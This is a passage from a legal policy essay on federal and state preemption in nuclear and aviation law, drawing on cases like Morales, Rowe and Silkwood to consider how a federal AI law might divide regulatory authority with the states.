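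Companies may find it harder to challenge a water law that is not specifically about nuclear plants. Holtec is also dismantling the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and in September 2026 it lost an appeal over releasing that plant's radioactive water into Cape Cod Bay (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*). The state's environmental agency blocked the discharge of up to 1.1 million gallons (Haeffner, 2026, *MassDEP Blocks Holtec's Plan to Discharge Industrial Wastewater into Cape Cod Bay*). When the agency first refused permission in 2024, it relied on a state law that protects certain coastal waters from all kinds of industrial waste.

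Massachusetts would have a better argument than New York under a purpose test, because its legislators did not write its law with Pilgrim's water in mind. That difference might not help under the effects test as Karas applied it, because Holtec would have to find another way to dispose of the water in either state. The Second Circuit's decision will not bind courts in Massachusetts, so the two states could end up with different outcomes.

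### What states could not control

States found many ways to influence nuclear power, but they did not take over the regulation of reactors. The NRC decides what emergency cooling a reactor needs, how strong its containment building must be and how its operators train, and no state has competing rules on these subjects. Minnesota's attempt to set its own limits on radioactive releases failed, and Vermont could not close a running plant over safety. Most disputes were about whether to build something, where to put waste, or what to do with a site after the reactor shut down.

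This is evidence that a federal boundary can hold where it matters most to companies. A manufacturer could design a reactor for one safety regulator instead of fifty. Court cases probably make the boundary look weaker than it was, because they leave out the rules that states never wrote because their lawyers advised against them. The boundary was clearest where it did not depend on motive. White had said that states could not regulate construction or operation for any reason, so a legislature could not justify a rule on reactor design with an economic argument.

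Oddly, though, a state worried about radiation could keep out new plants altogether under this division if it gave an economic reason, but it could not require an extra safety measure at a plant it was willing to accept. The Eighth Circuit had preempted Minnesota's limits partly to stop cautious states from holding back nuclear power, but California later held it back legally.

### Purpose and effects compared

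Under a purpose test, two states could pass the same law, and courts would strike it down only in the state that was more candid about its reasons. Legislators learn to keep their worries out of the record, so voters get a less honest account of why a law exists. Gorsuch warned about this subterfuge, and it had already happened in Vermont. Judges also have to find a single purpose for a legislature like New York's, which has more than 200 members.

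New York's case points to a problem that better evidence would not solve. The sponsors said that discharges would hurt tourism and property values, but only because people would be afraid of the water. Levenberg tied public perception to what people believed could happen to them if they swam or boated in the river. The economic harm was real in the sense that a buyer might pay less for a house, but it depended on a concern about radiation. A state could defend nearly any radiation rule this way, since the public usually fears what such rules restrict.

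The best argument for a purpose test is that Congress wrote one into the act. Subsection (k) uses the word "purposes", and a court cannot simply ignore it. The test also protects ordinary economic decisions. When a state utility commission refuses to let a utility charge customers for an expensive reactor upgrade, the decision may affect safety, but state commissions have always made such decisions. It can also catch some evasion, as it did in Vermont, but only because legislators there discussed their strategy on the record.

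Under an effects test, states gain less from careful wording, and a judge can apply the test without accusing anyone of dishonesty. But it can displace laws unrelated to nuclear policy. In *Boldt v. Northern States Power* (2016), a worker sued under Minnesota's ban on disability discrimination, saying that his employer had treated him as an alcoholic. A federal judge held that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the claim because the company had a federal duty to make sure that people with free access to its nuclear plant were reliable. Minnesota's ban was part of a general employment law that would have survived any purpose test.

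Vague state laws are also at risk. A trial judge reviewing a Washington law on radioactive waste that affected a federal nuclear site found that merely having to guess how the state would apply the law had a direct and substantial effect on federal decisions. If other courts followed that reasoning, a company could defeat a state law by showing that it was unclear.

*Holtec* is the most useful comparison because one judge applied both tests to the same law. He struggled with the purpose test and had little difficulty with the effects test. That favors the effects test as a way to stop evasion, but the ruling is from a trial court and is under appeal, and the test was easy to apply partly because he required so little effect. A stricter version, requiring the company to show that a state law would change people's exposure to radiation, would have let states regulate more. It would also have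 required judges to compare the safety of tanks, trucks and evaporation, a job Congress gave to the NRC.

Gorsuch's approach avoids much of this by looking at which activity a state regulates. Courts would not have to determine legislators' motives or measure how far a rule's effects spread. The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects closed to the states is closer to this approach than subsection (k) is. But the approach depends on what Congress lists. Virginia could prevent uranium milling by banning mining because Congress had not closed mining to the states. To close an earlier stage like that, Congress would have to name it in the statute.

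## Aviation law: which consumer, child and labor rules did states keep?

Courts in aviation cases seldom ask why a state passed a law, so careful wording has helped states less than it did with nuclear power. Aviation also has two boundaries between federal and state authority. Courts inferred the first from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which put flight safety and the use of airspace under one agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress wrote the second into the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which now bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier".

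The safety boundary is the closer parallel to federal control of catastrophic AI risk. The 1978 boundary is more relevant to state control of other harms, because it took from the states much of the consumer law that the AI bills would leave to them.

### Burbank's night curfew

Burbank, California, barred jets from taking off at Hollywood-Burbank Airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The ban affected one regularly scheduled flight, which left for San Diego at 11:30 p.m. on Sundays. Lockheed, which owned the airport, sued the city.

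In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Burbank's airport curfew by five votes to four. No federal statute expressly barred local curfews, but Justice William O. Douglas inferred a bar from the detail of federal rules on aircraft noise, which Congress had expanded in 1972. He also reasoned that if many cities copied Burbank, airlines would crowd their flights into the hours just before the curfews, adding to congestion and making the evenings noisier. The FAA had rejected a night restriction at Los Angeles in 1960 because of the disruption it could cause elsewhere.

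Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, replied that noise had always been a local concern and that committees of both houses had said there would be no change in the balance of power. Even the Solicitor General, who argues for the federal government in the Supreme Court, had opposed preemption, conceding only that cities could not manage the airspace. Rehnquist also thought that courts should be more reluctant to strike down a local law than to uphold one, because a city can do nothing if a court wrongly strikes down its law, whereas Congress can override a law that was wrongly upheld.

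Douglas quoted an earlier judge's remark that "the aircraft and its noise are indivisible". A town that limits the noise over its houses also decides which planes may fly there. State AI laws raise the same problem when a rule on a local harm, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm in children, forces a developer to retrain its model.

Several appeals courts have since held that federal law occupies the whole field of air safety, including the Third Circuit in *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a suit over injuries in turbulence.

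### What airport owners could still do

Burbank did not own its airport, and in a footnote Douglas left open what a city could do if it did. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the Supreme Court had made the owner of Pittsburgh's airport, not the airlines, compensate a neighbor whose home low flights had made unbearable. That was a good reason to treat owners differently, since an owner that has to pay for noise needs some way to limit it. The Transportation Secretary had told Congress in 1968 that owners could turn planes away over noise if they did not discriminate.

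The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used this power against Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. In February 1976, the Transportation Secretary allowed two airlines to fly it to Kennedy Airport for a trial period. The Port Authority, which runs Kennedy, banned it the next month while it studied the noise, then kept extending the ban. In June 1977, the Second Circuit held that an airport owner could set reasonable noise rules, even for a plane that a federal official had approved. But in September the court ended the ban, because after a year and a half the Port Authority still had not adopted a noise standard for Concorde. Flights to New York began that November.

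Congress narrowed airport owners' power in the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990. The act made airlines retire their loudest large jets by the end of 1999. In return, an airport owner generally needs the affected operators' agreement or the FAA's approval to restrict newer, quieter jets. A public authority had bought the Burbank airport in 1978, so it could request a curfew as the owner, but the FAA refused the request in 2009.

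In 2015 East Hampton, a Long Island town that owns a small airport, imposed night curfews and limited noisy aircraft to one trip a week in summer without getting the FAA's approval. The town argued that it didn't need approval because it no longer wanted federal airport grants. In *Friends of the East Hampton Airport v. Town of East Hampton* (2016), the Second Circuit held that the 1990 act applied anyway and blocked all the restrictions.

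A law review note on the Burbank case, *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc*, warned that courts might treat federal noise law as exclusive even where nobody enforced it, leaving people near airports with "virtually no protection". The owners' exception made the outcome less severe for about 17 years, until Congress made much of that exception depend on federal permission.

States would have a similar power when they are customers for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let them set rules for the AI they buy and use, which could influence developers that want government contracts. Those rules would not directly protect someone who uses a chatbot at home, and Congress might cut the power back if states used it aggressively, as the 1990 act suggests.

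### Drones and privacy

Newton, a city outside Boston, passed a drone ordinance in 2016 mainly to protect its residents' privacy. Owners had to register their drones with the city and keep them in sight. They also needed permission to fly over public property at any height, or over private property below 400 feet. FAA rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so the ordinance left them almost nowhere to fly without permission. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone certificate, sued.

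In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), federal trial judge William Young struck down all four requirements, despite Newton's concern for privacy, because they conflicted with federal rules. But he declined to hold that Congress had occupied the whole field of drone regulation, partly because the FAA had said that privacy and trespass were generally matters for state and local law.

Newton could therefore still punish someone who used a drone to film through a bedroom window, but it could not ban the drone from flying near the window. That leaves the state with laws that apply mostly after the harm has happened. Dividing AI regulation so that states could regulate what users do with a model, but not how developers build it, could have the same effect.

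### Fare advertising and the words "relating to"

Before 1978, a federal board set interstate airfares, while states could regulate fares within their borders and apply their own laws against deceptive trade practices. Congress then ended most federal control of fares to encourage competition. It also barred states from enforcing laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" so that they could not replace the old federal rules with their own.

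Airlines soon began to advertise fares that left out some charges. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Texas's lawyer gave the example of a $321 fare advertised as $298, with the rest in the fine print. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that lawyers for 34 states had told several airlines in 1988 that their promotions violated state guidelines. Federal rules at the time let airlines put the extra charges in fine print. State attorneys general had written the guidelines to explain how ordinary consumer protection statutes applied to airlines, not to create new law.

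In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that states could not enforce the guidelines on fare advertising. Justice Antonin Scalia gave "relating to" its broad dictionary meaning, so states could not enforce any law that had a connection with airline fares or referred to them. This was true even if the law agreed with federal policy or applied to every industry. Scalia thought exempting general laws would create "an utterly irrational loophole", since a general law could interfere with fares just as effectively as one aimed at airlines.

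He also explained how advertising rules affect fares. Most of a flight's cost is the same however many people are on board, so airlines sell some seats at high prices to business travelers and fill the rest with cheaper tickets that carry many restrictions. If every advertisement must list the restrictions prominently, short advertisements for cheap tickets become impractical, and airlines compete less on price.

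The Senate's version of the bill would have barred only state laws "determining" routes, schedules or fares, and Scalia took Congress's choice of "relating to" instead as evidence that it wanted to bar more. He accepted that some state laws would affect fares in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" to be barred, and said the ruling did not threaten laws against gambling and prostitution. He declined to say where the limit lay.

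Scalia pointed out that the Transportation Department could still act against deceptive advertisements. The department eventually adopted the rule the states had wanted, which took effect in January 2012, more than 23 years after their warning. It requires airlines to include all mandatory taxes and fees in the fares they advertise.

### Frequent flyers and the contract exception

In 1988, American Airlines limited the seats and dates for which members of its frequent flyer program could use their miles. Members in Illinois sued because American applied the new limits to miles they had already earned. They argued that American had violated the state's Consumer Fraud Act and broken its contract with them.

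In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the fraud claims but let the contract claims continue. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the Consumer Fraud Act imposes the state's own standard of fair dealing, while enforcing a contract only holds the airline to its promise. Justice John Paul Stevens would have allowed both claims. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, considered both related to rates and services and rejected the exception for contracts.

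The exception is narrower than it first appears. In 2008, Northwest Airlines expelled Binyomin Ginsberg, who had its highest frequent flyer status, from the frequent flyer program, saying he had abused it. He had contacted the airline 24 times in about seven months, including nine times about late bags. Ginsberg suspected that Northwest wanted to save money before its merger with Delta. The program's terms let the airline decide "in its sole judgment" what counted as abuse, so he relied on a state-law rule requiring both sides of a contract to act in good faith.

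In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim. Minnesota law, which applied, does not let companies opt out of the duty of good faith, so the duty came from the state rather than the parties' agreement. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that what matters is "the effect of a state law, regulation, or provision, not its form". Federal law could therefore preempt judge-made rules as well as statutes.

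Airline customers kept the right to enforce terms that the airlines had written. Users of an AI service would be in a similarly weak position if a court read a federal AI law as broadly as courts have read the aviation law, because the company writes the terms of service and can reserve the right to change them.

### Stranded passengers

In the winter of 2006 to 2007, some passengers spent hours on the runway in New York without food or water. Delays at Kennedy lasted up to 10 hours, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court strikes down New York airline passenger rights law* (2008). New York became the first state to pass a passengers' bill of rights, which required airlines to supply fresh air, light, working toilets, food and drinking water after three hours on the ground.

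A federal trial judge upheld the law, but the Second Circuit reversed in *Air Transport Ass'n of America v. Cuomo* (2008), within three months of the law's taking effect. The judges had "little difficulty" concluding that food and toilets are part of an airline's service. New York argued that these were basic human needs, and the court answered that necessities relate to service as much as luxuries do. It added that New York's own statute used the phrases "electric generation service" and "waste removal service".

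The Third and Ninth Circuits had defined "service" more narrowly, limiting it to matters such as schedules and destinations and excluding drinks, baggage handling and help for passengers. New York might have won under that definition, but the Second Circuit thought the Supreme Court had recently ruled it out.

At least nine other states were considering similar bills. The court said it did not matter that these bills would have imposed the same main duties, because the 1978 clause applies to consistent state laws too. It also suggested that New York's law might be an invalid safety rule, since otherwise one state could ban soda on departing flights while another required food without allergens. According to Business Travel News, the judges called the law's goals "laudable" but held that only the federal government could enact it.

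In December 2009, the Transportation Department required airlines to provide food and water after two hours on the tarmac and, on domestic flights, normally to let passengers off within three. The federal rule was stronger than New York's law, which had not given passengers a right to get off. But it took almost two years, and no state could protect passengers in the meantime.

### Maine's tobacco law

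The Second Circuit relied on a decision about trucking, to which Congress had extended the airline clause in 1994 in nearly the same words. The case concerned a Maine law meant to keep tobacco from children. In 2003, the state required online tobacco sellers to use a delivery company that checked whether the buyer was old enough. *New Hampshire Motor Transport Association v. Rowe* (Bryans, 2007) notes that Maine also wanted to collect its tobacco taxes.

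In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transp. Ass'n* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the requirement. The law formally applied to tobacco sellers, but in effect it determined the services that delivery companies had to offer. Lee's *More on Yesterday's Opinion in Rowe v. New Hamp. MTA* (2008) points out that the Court applied the *Morales* reading of the clause even though the ruling made it harder to keep tobacco from minors. The Congressional Research Service's *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* emphasizes that a "significant impact" on carriers' prices, routes or services was enough for preemption.

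Maine argued that public health deserved an exception. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that Congress had listed several exceptions in the trucking statute, including one for insurance, but none for public health. He distinguished Maine's law from one that affects truck drivers only as members of the public, such as a ban on smoking in public places.

Maine Attorney General Steve Rowe said in his office's *US Supreme Court Issues Ruling in Rowe v NH Motor Transportation* (2008) that the decision had taken away one of the state's tools for reducing youth smoking. Maine could still punish sellers for supplying minors, but it could no longer require age checks on delivery. Congress restored an age check in 2010 with a statute that requires online cigarette sellers to have carriers verify the recipient's age.

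This is probably the most worrying aviation precedent for AI. Nobody doubted that Maine was protecting children, which nearly every proposal for a split would leave to the states. Maine lost because its law worked by changing what a federally protected business did. A state law requiring chatbot companies to verify ages would work the same way.

### Labor law

States kept more of their labor law than of their consumer law. California entitles most workers to a 30-minute meal break if they work more than five hours, and to ten minutes of rest for every four hours. Flight attendants based in California, who spent about 31.5 percent of their working time in the state, sued Virgin America for not providing these breaks, among other violations. The judgment against the airline was $83 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virgin America $83 Million California Labor Award Partly Undone* (2021).

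In *Bernstein v. Virgin America, Inc.* (2021), Virgin argued that federal law had occupied the field. FAA rules at the time limited most flight attendants' duty periods to 14 hours and required nine hours of rest afterward, but the Ninth Circuit held that this left room for state rules on breaks. Virgin also argued that attendants could not stop work in the air because they had safety duties throughout the flight. The court answered that the FAA requires a minimum number of attendants to perform those duties, so the airline could add another on longer flights. The workers lost their minimum wage claims, but only because Virgin's pay system complied with California law.

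The court also held that the break rules did not violate the 1978 clause. Virgin America's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had refused to consider how much the breaks would affect prices and services. According to the airline, the Ninth Circuit struck down general laws only if they bound an airline to a particular price, route or service, while four other circuits asked whether the effect was significant.

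Virgin had a reasonable argument under *Morales*, because an extra attendant costs money and the airline may pass that cost on to passengers. But a minimum wage and workers' compensation insurance also cost money. If any significant cost were enough to preempt a state law, airlines could escape most state employment law, and nothing in the history of deregulation suggests that Congress wanted that. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022. California relaxed its own rule in 2023, when it exempted cabin crews whose union contracts deal with meal and rest breaks.

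Courts have also let states apply general employment laws to airlines. Proskauer's *Bernstein v. Virgin Am., Inc.* (2021) notes that the Ninth Circuit let California apply its wage-statement rules to United's pilots. In *Aloha Islandair v. Tseu* (1997), the same court let Hawaii apply its disability discrimination law to an airline that had refused to hire a pilot with sight in only one eye. In the *Boldt* case, by contrast, a disability claim failed because of federal rules on access to nuclear plants.

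Courts have disagreed about laws that decide who counts as an employee. In *California Trucking Association v. Bonta* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's strict test, which can force trucking companies to treat independent drivers as employees. The First Circuit had rejected part of a similar Massachusetts test in 2016.

Federal law has overridden state labor law where it affected what passengers buy. When American Airlines in Boston began charging $2 a bag for curbside check-in, many passengers mistook the fee for a tip, and the baggage handlers' income fell. A jury awarded the workers damages under Massachusetts' tips law. In *DiFiore v. American Airlines* (2011), the First Circuit overturned the award because the law would have controlled how the airline priced and presented a service.

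Federal control of aviation safety has also blocked state labor claims. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a flight engineer said that the airline had retaliated against him for questioning a colleague's fitness to fly. The Ninth Circuit held that federal law preempted his claim under California's whistleblower statute, because deciding it would have required examining federal standards for pilots. Airline workers have a federal whistleblower law, passed in 2000. If a court treated state whistleblower protections as rules on catastrophic risk, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt them without giving staff at AI developers a federal replacement.

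### How companies use broad wording

States trying to restrict nuclear power had a reason to describe safety rules as economic ones. Airlines also have a reason to describe state rules as economic, because they can escape a state's consumer law by showing that it concerns prices or services.

In 2012, California sued Delta because its phone app collected personal information without a privacy policy, which state law required of online services generally. Although a privacy policy has little to do with flying, passengers used the app to check in and manage their bookings, and a California appeals court held in 2016 that the 1978 act preempted the suit. A hotel chain with a similar app would still have had to post a policy.

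The airlines' trade group attacked New York's passenger law, arguing that a patchwork of state and local rules "would be impractical and harmful to consumer interests". After the group won, Congress considered a federal bill on the same subject. The group did not oppose the whole bill, but the law firm Katten reported that it disagreed with a requirement that planes return to the gate after three hours. In the Ginsberg case, the *Amicus Brief* of IATA, the international airline association, presented the rabbi's lawsuit as part of a threat to harmonized consumer rules around the world.

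The industry may have been right on some points. Returning a plane to the gate in a snowstorm can lengthen a delay, and airlines do face rules from many governments. But a company can sincerely want uniform rules and also want few of them, and arguing for federal authority helps it most when the federal rule is weak or does not yet exist.

Companies that fail to get a state rule displaced in court can also ask a federal agency to set it aside. According to CELA's *Ninth Circuit*, an article from an association of California employment lawyers, the Ninth Circuit held seven years before *Bernstein* that the 1994 trucking statute did not displace California's break rules. Trucking groups then asked the Transportation Department to set the rules aside under a different statute, which gives it that power over state rules on truck safety. The department had rejected a similar request in 2008 because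 California's breaks applied to workers generally and were not safety rules. It reversed itself in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the new decision in January 2021, a month before it first ruled for the flight attendants. As a result, most truck drivers covered by federal rules on working hours lost breaks that flight attendants kept.

If federal law covered testing for catastrophic risk, an AI developer could similarly describe a state's child safety tests as additional testing of the same model. The success of that argument would depend on the law's wording and on any power Congress gave an agency to interpret it.

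### Would narrower words have changed the result?

Supporters of an AI split can fairly object that Congress had a different aim in 1978, when it decided that competition should determine what airlines charged and offered. Even a sensible state consumer rule could undermine that policy, and the courts repeatedly relied on Congress's aim. By regulating catastrophic AI risk, Congress would not be deciding to leave chatbot safety or hiring discrimination to the market. The airline cases are a closer guide to the White House's proposal for a light national standard for AI development and use.

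Bullock adds that even the 1978 act left most state aviation law in place. States kept their rules on matters such as lost luggage, zoning around airports and the duties of airport security staff. By then, governments had regulated air travel for decades, and Congress knew which kinds of state law it wanted to remove.

The statute's wording still mattered. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), a New Hampshire company had towed a man's car while he was seriously ill and then traded it away. The company argued that the federal trucking statute blocked his suit under the state's consumer protection law. Congress had copied the airline clause for trucks but added the phrase "with respect to the transportation of property". The Supreme Court unanimously let him sue because his complaint concerned what the company did with the car after towing it.

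The Court has also read "relate to" more narrowly outside aviation. *Morales* borrowed its broad reading from cases about employee benefit plans, where federal law displaces state laws that "relate to" a plan. In 1995, *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers* narrowed that reading for benefit plans, because almost everything is related if a court counts indirect connections. The Court kept the broad reading for airlines, so a drafter who used the phrase for AI could not be sure which reading a court would follow.

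Savings clauses work better when Congress writes them together with the preemption clause. The airline industry's savings clause dated from 1958, before Congress barred state rules on fares, and Scalia dismissed it as "a relic". In *Ginsberg*, Alito contrasted it with the Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971, which had both clauses from the start. That act's preemption clause covers only "a law or regulation", and the Court held in 2002 that it did not block an injury suit over a boat engine. The AI bills' savings clauses would also be written together with their preemption clauses, so courts would have less reason to discount them.

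Congress could therefore avoid much of what happened in *Morales* and *Rowe* by listing the subjects that states may not regulate and protecting general consumer, child safety and employment law in the same statute. To prevent another *Burbank*, in which the Court inferred preemption although no clause required it, Congress would also have to bar courts from inferring from the federal safety rules that federal law occupies a wider field. Even then, a court could strike down a state rule that obstructed a federal one, as in *Geier*.

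## Can injury suits stay with the states when safety rules are federal?

When a jury makes a company pay for an unsafe design, other companies have a reason to change theirs. In a 1959 labor case, the Supreme Court wrote that "regulation can be as effectively exerted through an award of damages" as through a direct order. So states keep some control of safety if their juries can still decide what was careless, even when the safety rules are federal. But if federal law also blocks the suits, injured people may get nothing, because safety agencies can fine companies but seldom compensate victims.

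Courts have looked for a compromise by separating the standard of care in a negligence suit, which is how careful the defendant had to be, from the remedy, which is what the injured person receives if the defendant fell short. A court can take both from state law, or take the standard from federal law and the remedy from state law, and the choice often decides who wins.

### The Silkwood verdict

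Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for reactors. On three days in November 1974, monitors detected plutonium on her body, and a company team then found it in her apartment. She died in a car accident the following week. Her father sued Kerr-McGee on behalf of her estate under Oklahoma law. Nobody proved how the plutonium had left the plant. The jury rejected Kerr-McGee's allegation that Silkwood had taken it herself to embarrass the company.

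Federal investigators found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. But a federal official testified that he did not think the plant kept radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", as the rules required. The judge told the jurors that federal standards did not bind them. They awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. An appeals court canceled the punitive damages as an intrusion on federal regulation.

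In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Less than a year earlier, Justice Byron White had written in *Pacific Gas* that the federal government occupied the whole field of nuclear safety. He now wrote that this field did not include damages for radiation injuries. Congress had created no federal remedy for them, and he found it hard to believe that it had removed the state ones without saying so. White admitted there was tension between exclusive federal regulation and state damages, but concluded that Congress had meant "to tolerate" it. Federal law would block an award only if state and federal standards could not be reconciled or the award frustrated federal aims.

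The four dissenters accepted that Oklahoma could compensate victims, but thought punitive damages contradicted *Pacific Gas*. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that a company ordered to pay compensation can keep following federal standards and treat the payments as a cost. Punitive awards, he argued, may keep growing until the company also meets the jury's standard. He noted that the $10 million award was 100 times the largest fine federal regulators could impose for a single violation. Justice Lewis Powell objected that lay jurors had "no competency to understand" nuclear technology.

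The dissenters were right that the result is hard to reconcile with a purpose test, since punitive damages are openly meant to change how a plant operates. But barring only punitive damages would not have kept juries out of safety decisions. Compensation for a serious accident can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, which also gives an operator a strong reason to change a design. White conceded that ordinary damages could have this effect and thought Congress had accepted it.

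Kerr-McGee settled with the estate in 1986 for $1.38 million. Two years later, Congress partly adopted the dissenters' view by barring punitive damages against nuclear companies whose liability the government has agreed to cover.

### A scaffold and a firing

The next two cases concerned injuries that had less to do with radiation. A worker named Miller fell from a scaffold at a federally owned nuclear plant in Ohio, allegedly because of a protruding bolt. After receiving workers' compensation from Ohio, he asked for the extra payment that the state's constitution provides when an employer's violation of a safety rule causes an injury. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed it. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that the "incidental regulatory effects" of such payments intrude much less on a federal project than direct regulation does, because the company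 could choose to leave its scaffolds unchanged and pay the extra amount if a worker was injured.

Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained in 1984 that co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. General Electric fired her, and she sued under state law for emotional distress. In *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let her suit proceed. Blackmun, who had dissented in *Silkwood*, wrote the opinion. He acknowledged that such suits might influence how a company runs its plant, but found that their effect on radiation safety decisions was not "direct and substantial" enough for federal law to preempt them. He added that it would be odd to block a suit over retaliation when *Silkwood* allowed one over radiation itself.

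The same test does not always favor the states. Judge Karas used it in 2025 to strike down New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson. The ruling in *English* mattered to whistleblowers because the federal law protecting them provided no punitive damages, often the most valuable part of a state claim, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Whistle-Blowers Still Can Sue, Justices Rule*. A safety researcher fired by an AI developer could rely on *English* if the developer argued that federal safety rules had displaced the researcher's state-law claim.

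### The Price-Anderson Act

Companies that considered building reactors in the 1950s feared that one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. An operator could be required to carry up to $60 million in private insurance or similar protection, the government would cover the next $500 million, and total liability for a single accident was capped at the sum of the two. Operators now cover nearly all the cost, through insurance and a shared pool that together provide roughly $16 billion.

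After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, injured people sued in both state and federal courts, and the defendants had no way to bring the cases together. Congress changed the procedure in 1988. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) sets out how it now works:

1. A suit over harm from a nuclear incident counts as a federal claim, called a public liability action, and either side can bring it into federal court.
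2. The court takes the "substantive rules for decision" from the law of the state where the incident happened, unless that law is inconsistent with the act's section on liability and insurance.
3. If the plaintiffs win, the act's liability limit and its restriction on punitive damages can apply.

The act does not specify whether "substantive rules" include the standard of care. In the Three Mile Island litigation, *In re TMI*, the Third Circuit held in 1991 and 1995 that the standard must come from federal rules, because only the federal government may decide how much radiation is safe. Plaintiffs had to show that the plant had released more radiation than the federal limits allowed. The court refused to use the rule that releases must be as low as reasonably achievable, which had helped the Silkwoods, because a jury applying it would in effect choose its own limit.

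Landowners near Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant outside Denver, turned to state law after their federal judgment was overturned. Workers at the plant had mishandled radioactive waste for years, and property values fell after the FBI raided it in 1989. A jury awarded the landowners about $177 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the court added $549 million in interest. The companies that had run the plant got the judgment overturned by arguing that contamination and lower property values alone did not prove a "nuclear incident". The landowners then accepted that argument, dropped their federal claim and asked for judgment on the jury's verdict under Colorado nuisance law.

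Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, called this "a little judicial jiu-jitsu" in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation* (2015) and ruled for the neighbors. He held that the companies had raised field preemption too late and would have lost on it anyway. Nothing in the act expressly barred state claims by people who alleged a nuclear incident but failed to prove one. He thought it strange that Congress would guarantee payment for large nuclear accidents but forbid any for smaller harms. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims* that the decision departed from every other federal circuit that had considered the issue. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million.

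*Cook* and *TMI* do not quite contradict each other, since *Cook* let plaintiffs avoid the federal claim and *TMI* decided what they had to prove under it. The direct conflict came in 2024 with *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.* Two sisters near St. Louis both developed a blood cancer after living in apartments that flooded with water from a creek beside an old radioactive waste site. Judge Arnold (2024) held for the Eighth Circuit that they could rely on Missouri's standard of care as well as the federal one. He read the act literally, reasoning that state law applies unless it is inconsistent with the section on liability, which does not mention federal radiation limits.

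The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in April 2026 that this was wrong. It argued that Congress had borrowed state law only to fill gaps, such as how to prove causation or how long a victim has to sue. It also argued that *Silkwood* never decided whether a state could demand more care than federal rules do, because Kerr-McGee had broken those rules. That reading is narrow, since the trial judge had let the jury set its own standard.

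Even so, the Department of Justice advised the Court to wait, partly because Missouri's standard might match the federal one. The Court declined the case on May 18. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026) counts five circuits that require the federal standard. The department counts three, because it thinks the other two never decided the question. So 38 years after Congress wrote the clause, a nuclear company that obeys every federal limit has a complete defense in Pennsylvania but not in Missouri.

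### Aviation: flying the plane and designing it

Aviation has no equivalent of Price-Anderson, so the courts divided federal and state authority themselves. In August 1991, severe turbulence injured passengers on an American Airlines flight from New York to Puerto Rico. They said the pilots should have avoided it and the crew should have warned them. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), the Third Circuit held that federal law sets the standard of care for air safety, but that passengers can still recover damages under state or territorial law. Congress had preserved other legal remedies. It had also required airlines to carry insurance for injuries to passengers, a requirement that would make little sense if passengers could not sue.

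The passengers lost less than this suggests, because federal rules forbid operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner". If no specific rule covers what a pilot did, a jury can apply that general rule, and the trial may be close to an ordinary negligence trial.

The Third Circuit limited *Abdullah* in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a case about aircraft design. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his small Cessna crashed, and his widow blamed a faulty carburetor in an engine whose design the FAA had approved. The court held that state law governs such claims because FAA approval means only that a design meets minimum standards. It also relied on a 1994 statute in which Congress barred most suits over small planes and parts more than 18 years old. Congress would not have needed that limit if federal law already blocked design suits.

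The manufacturer then argued that it could not obey a state jury because it needed the FAA's permission to change the engine. In 2018 the Third Circuit rejected this argument two to one, because the company could have asked for permission and there was no evidence that the FAA would have refused. Generic drug makers had won with a similar argument in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, but they could not change their labels on their own.

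The 1994 statute also shows how much state juries can affect an industry. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed the cost of lawsuits, although recession and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales. Congress cut off the oldest claims and left the rest with the states.

The Ninth Circuit decides according to how closely federal rules cover the particular subject of a suit:

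- In *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007), passengers with blood clots said that airlines should have warned them about sitting still on long flights. Federal rules specify in detail what airlines must tell passengers, so a state could not require another warning.
- In *Martin v. Midwest Express* (2009), a pregnant passenger fell from a plane's folding stairs, which had only one handrail. Federal rules had almost nothing on such stairs, so state law applied.
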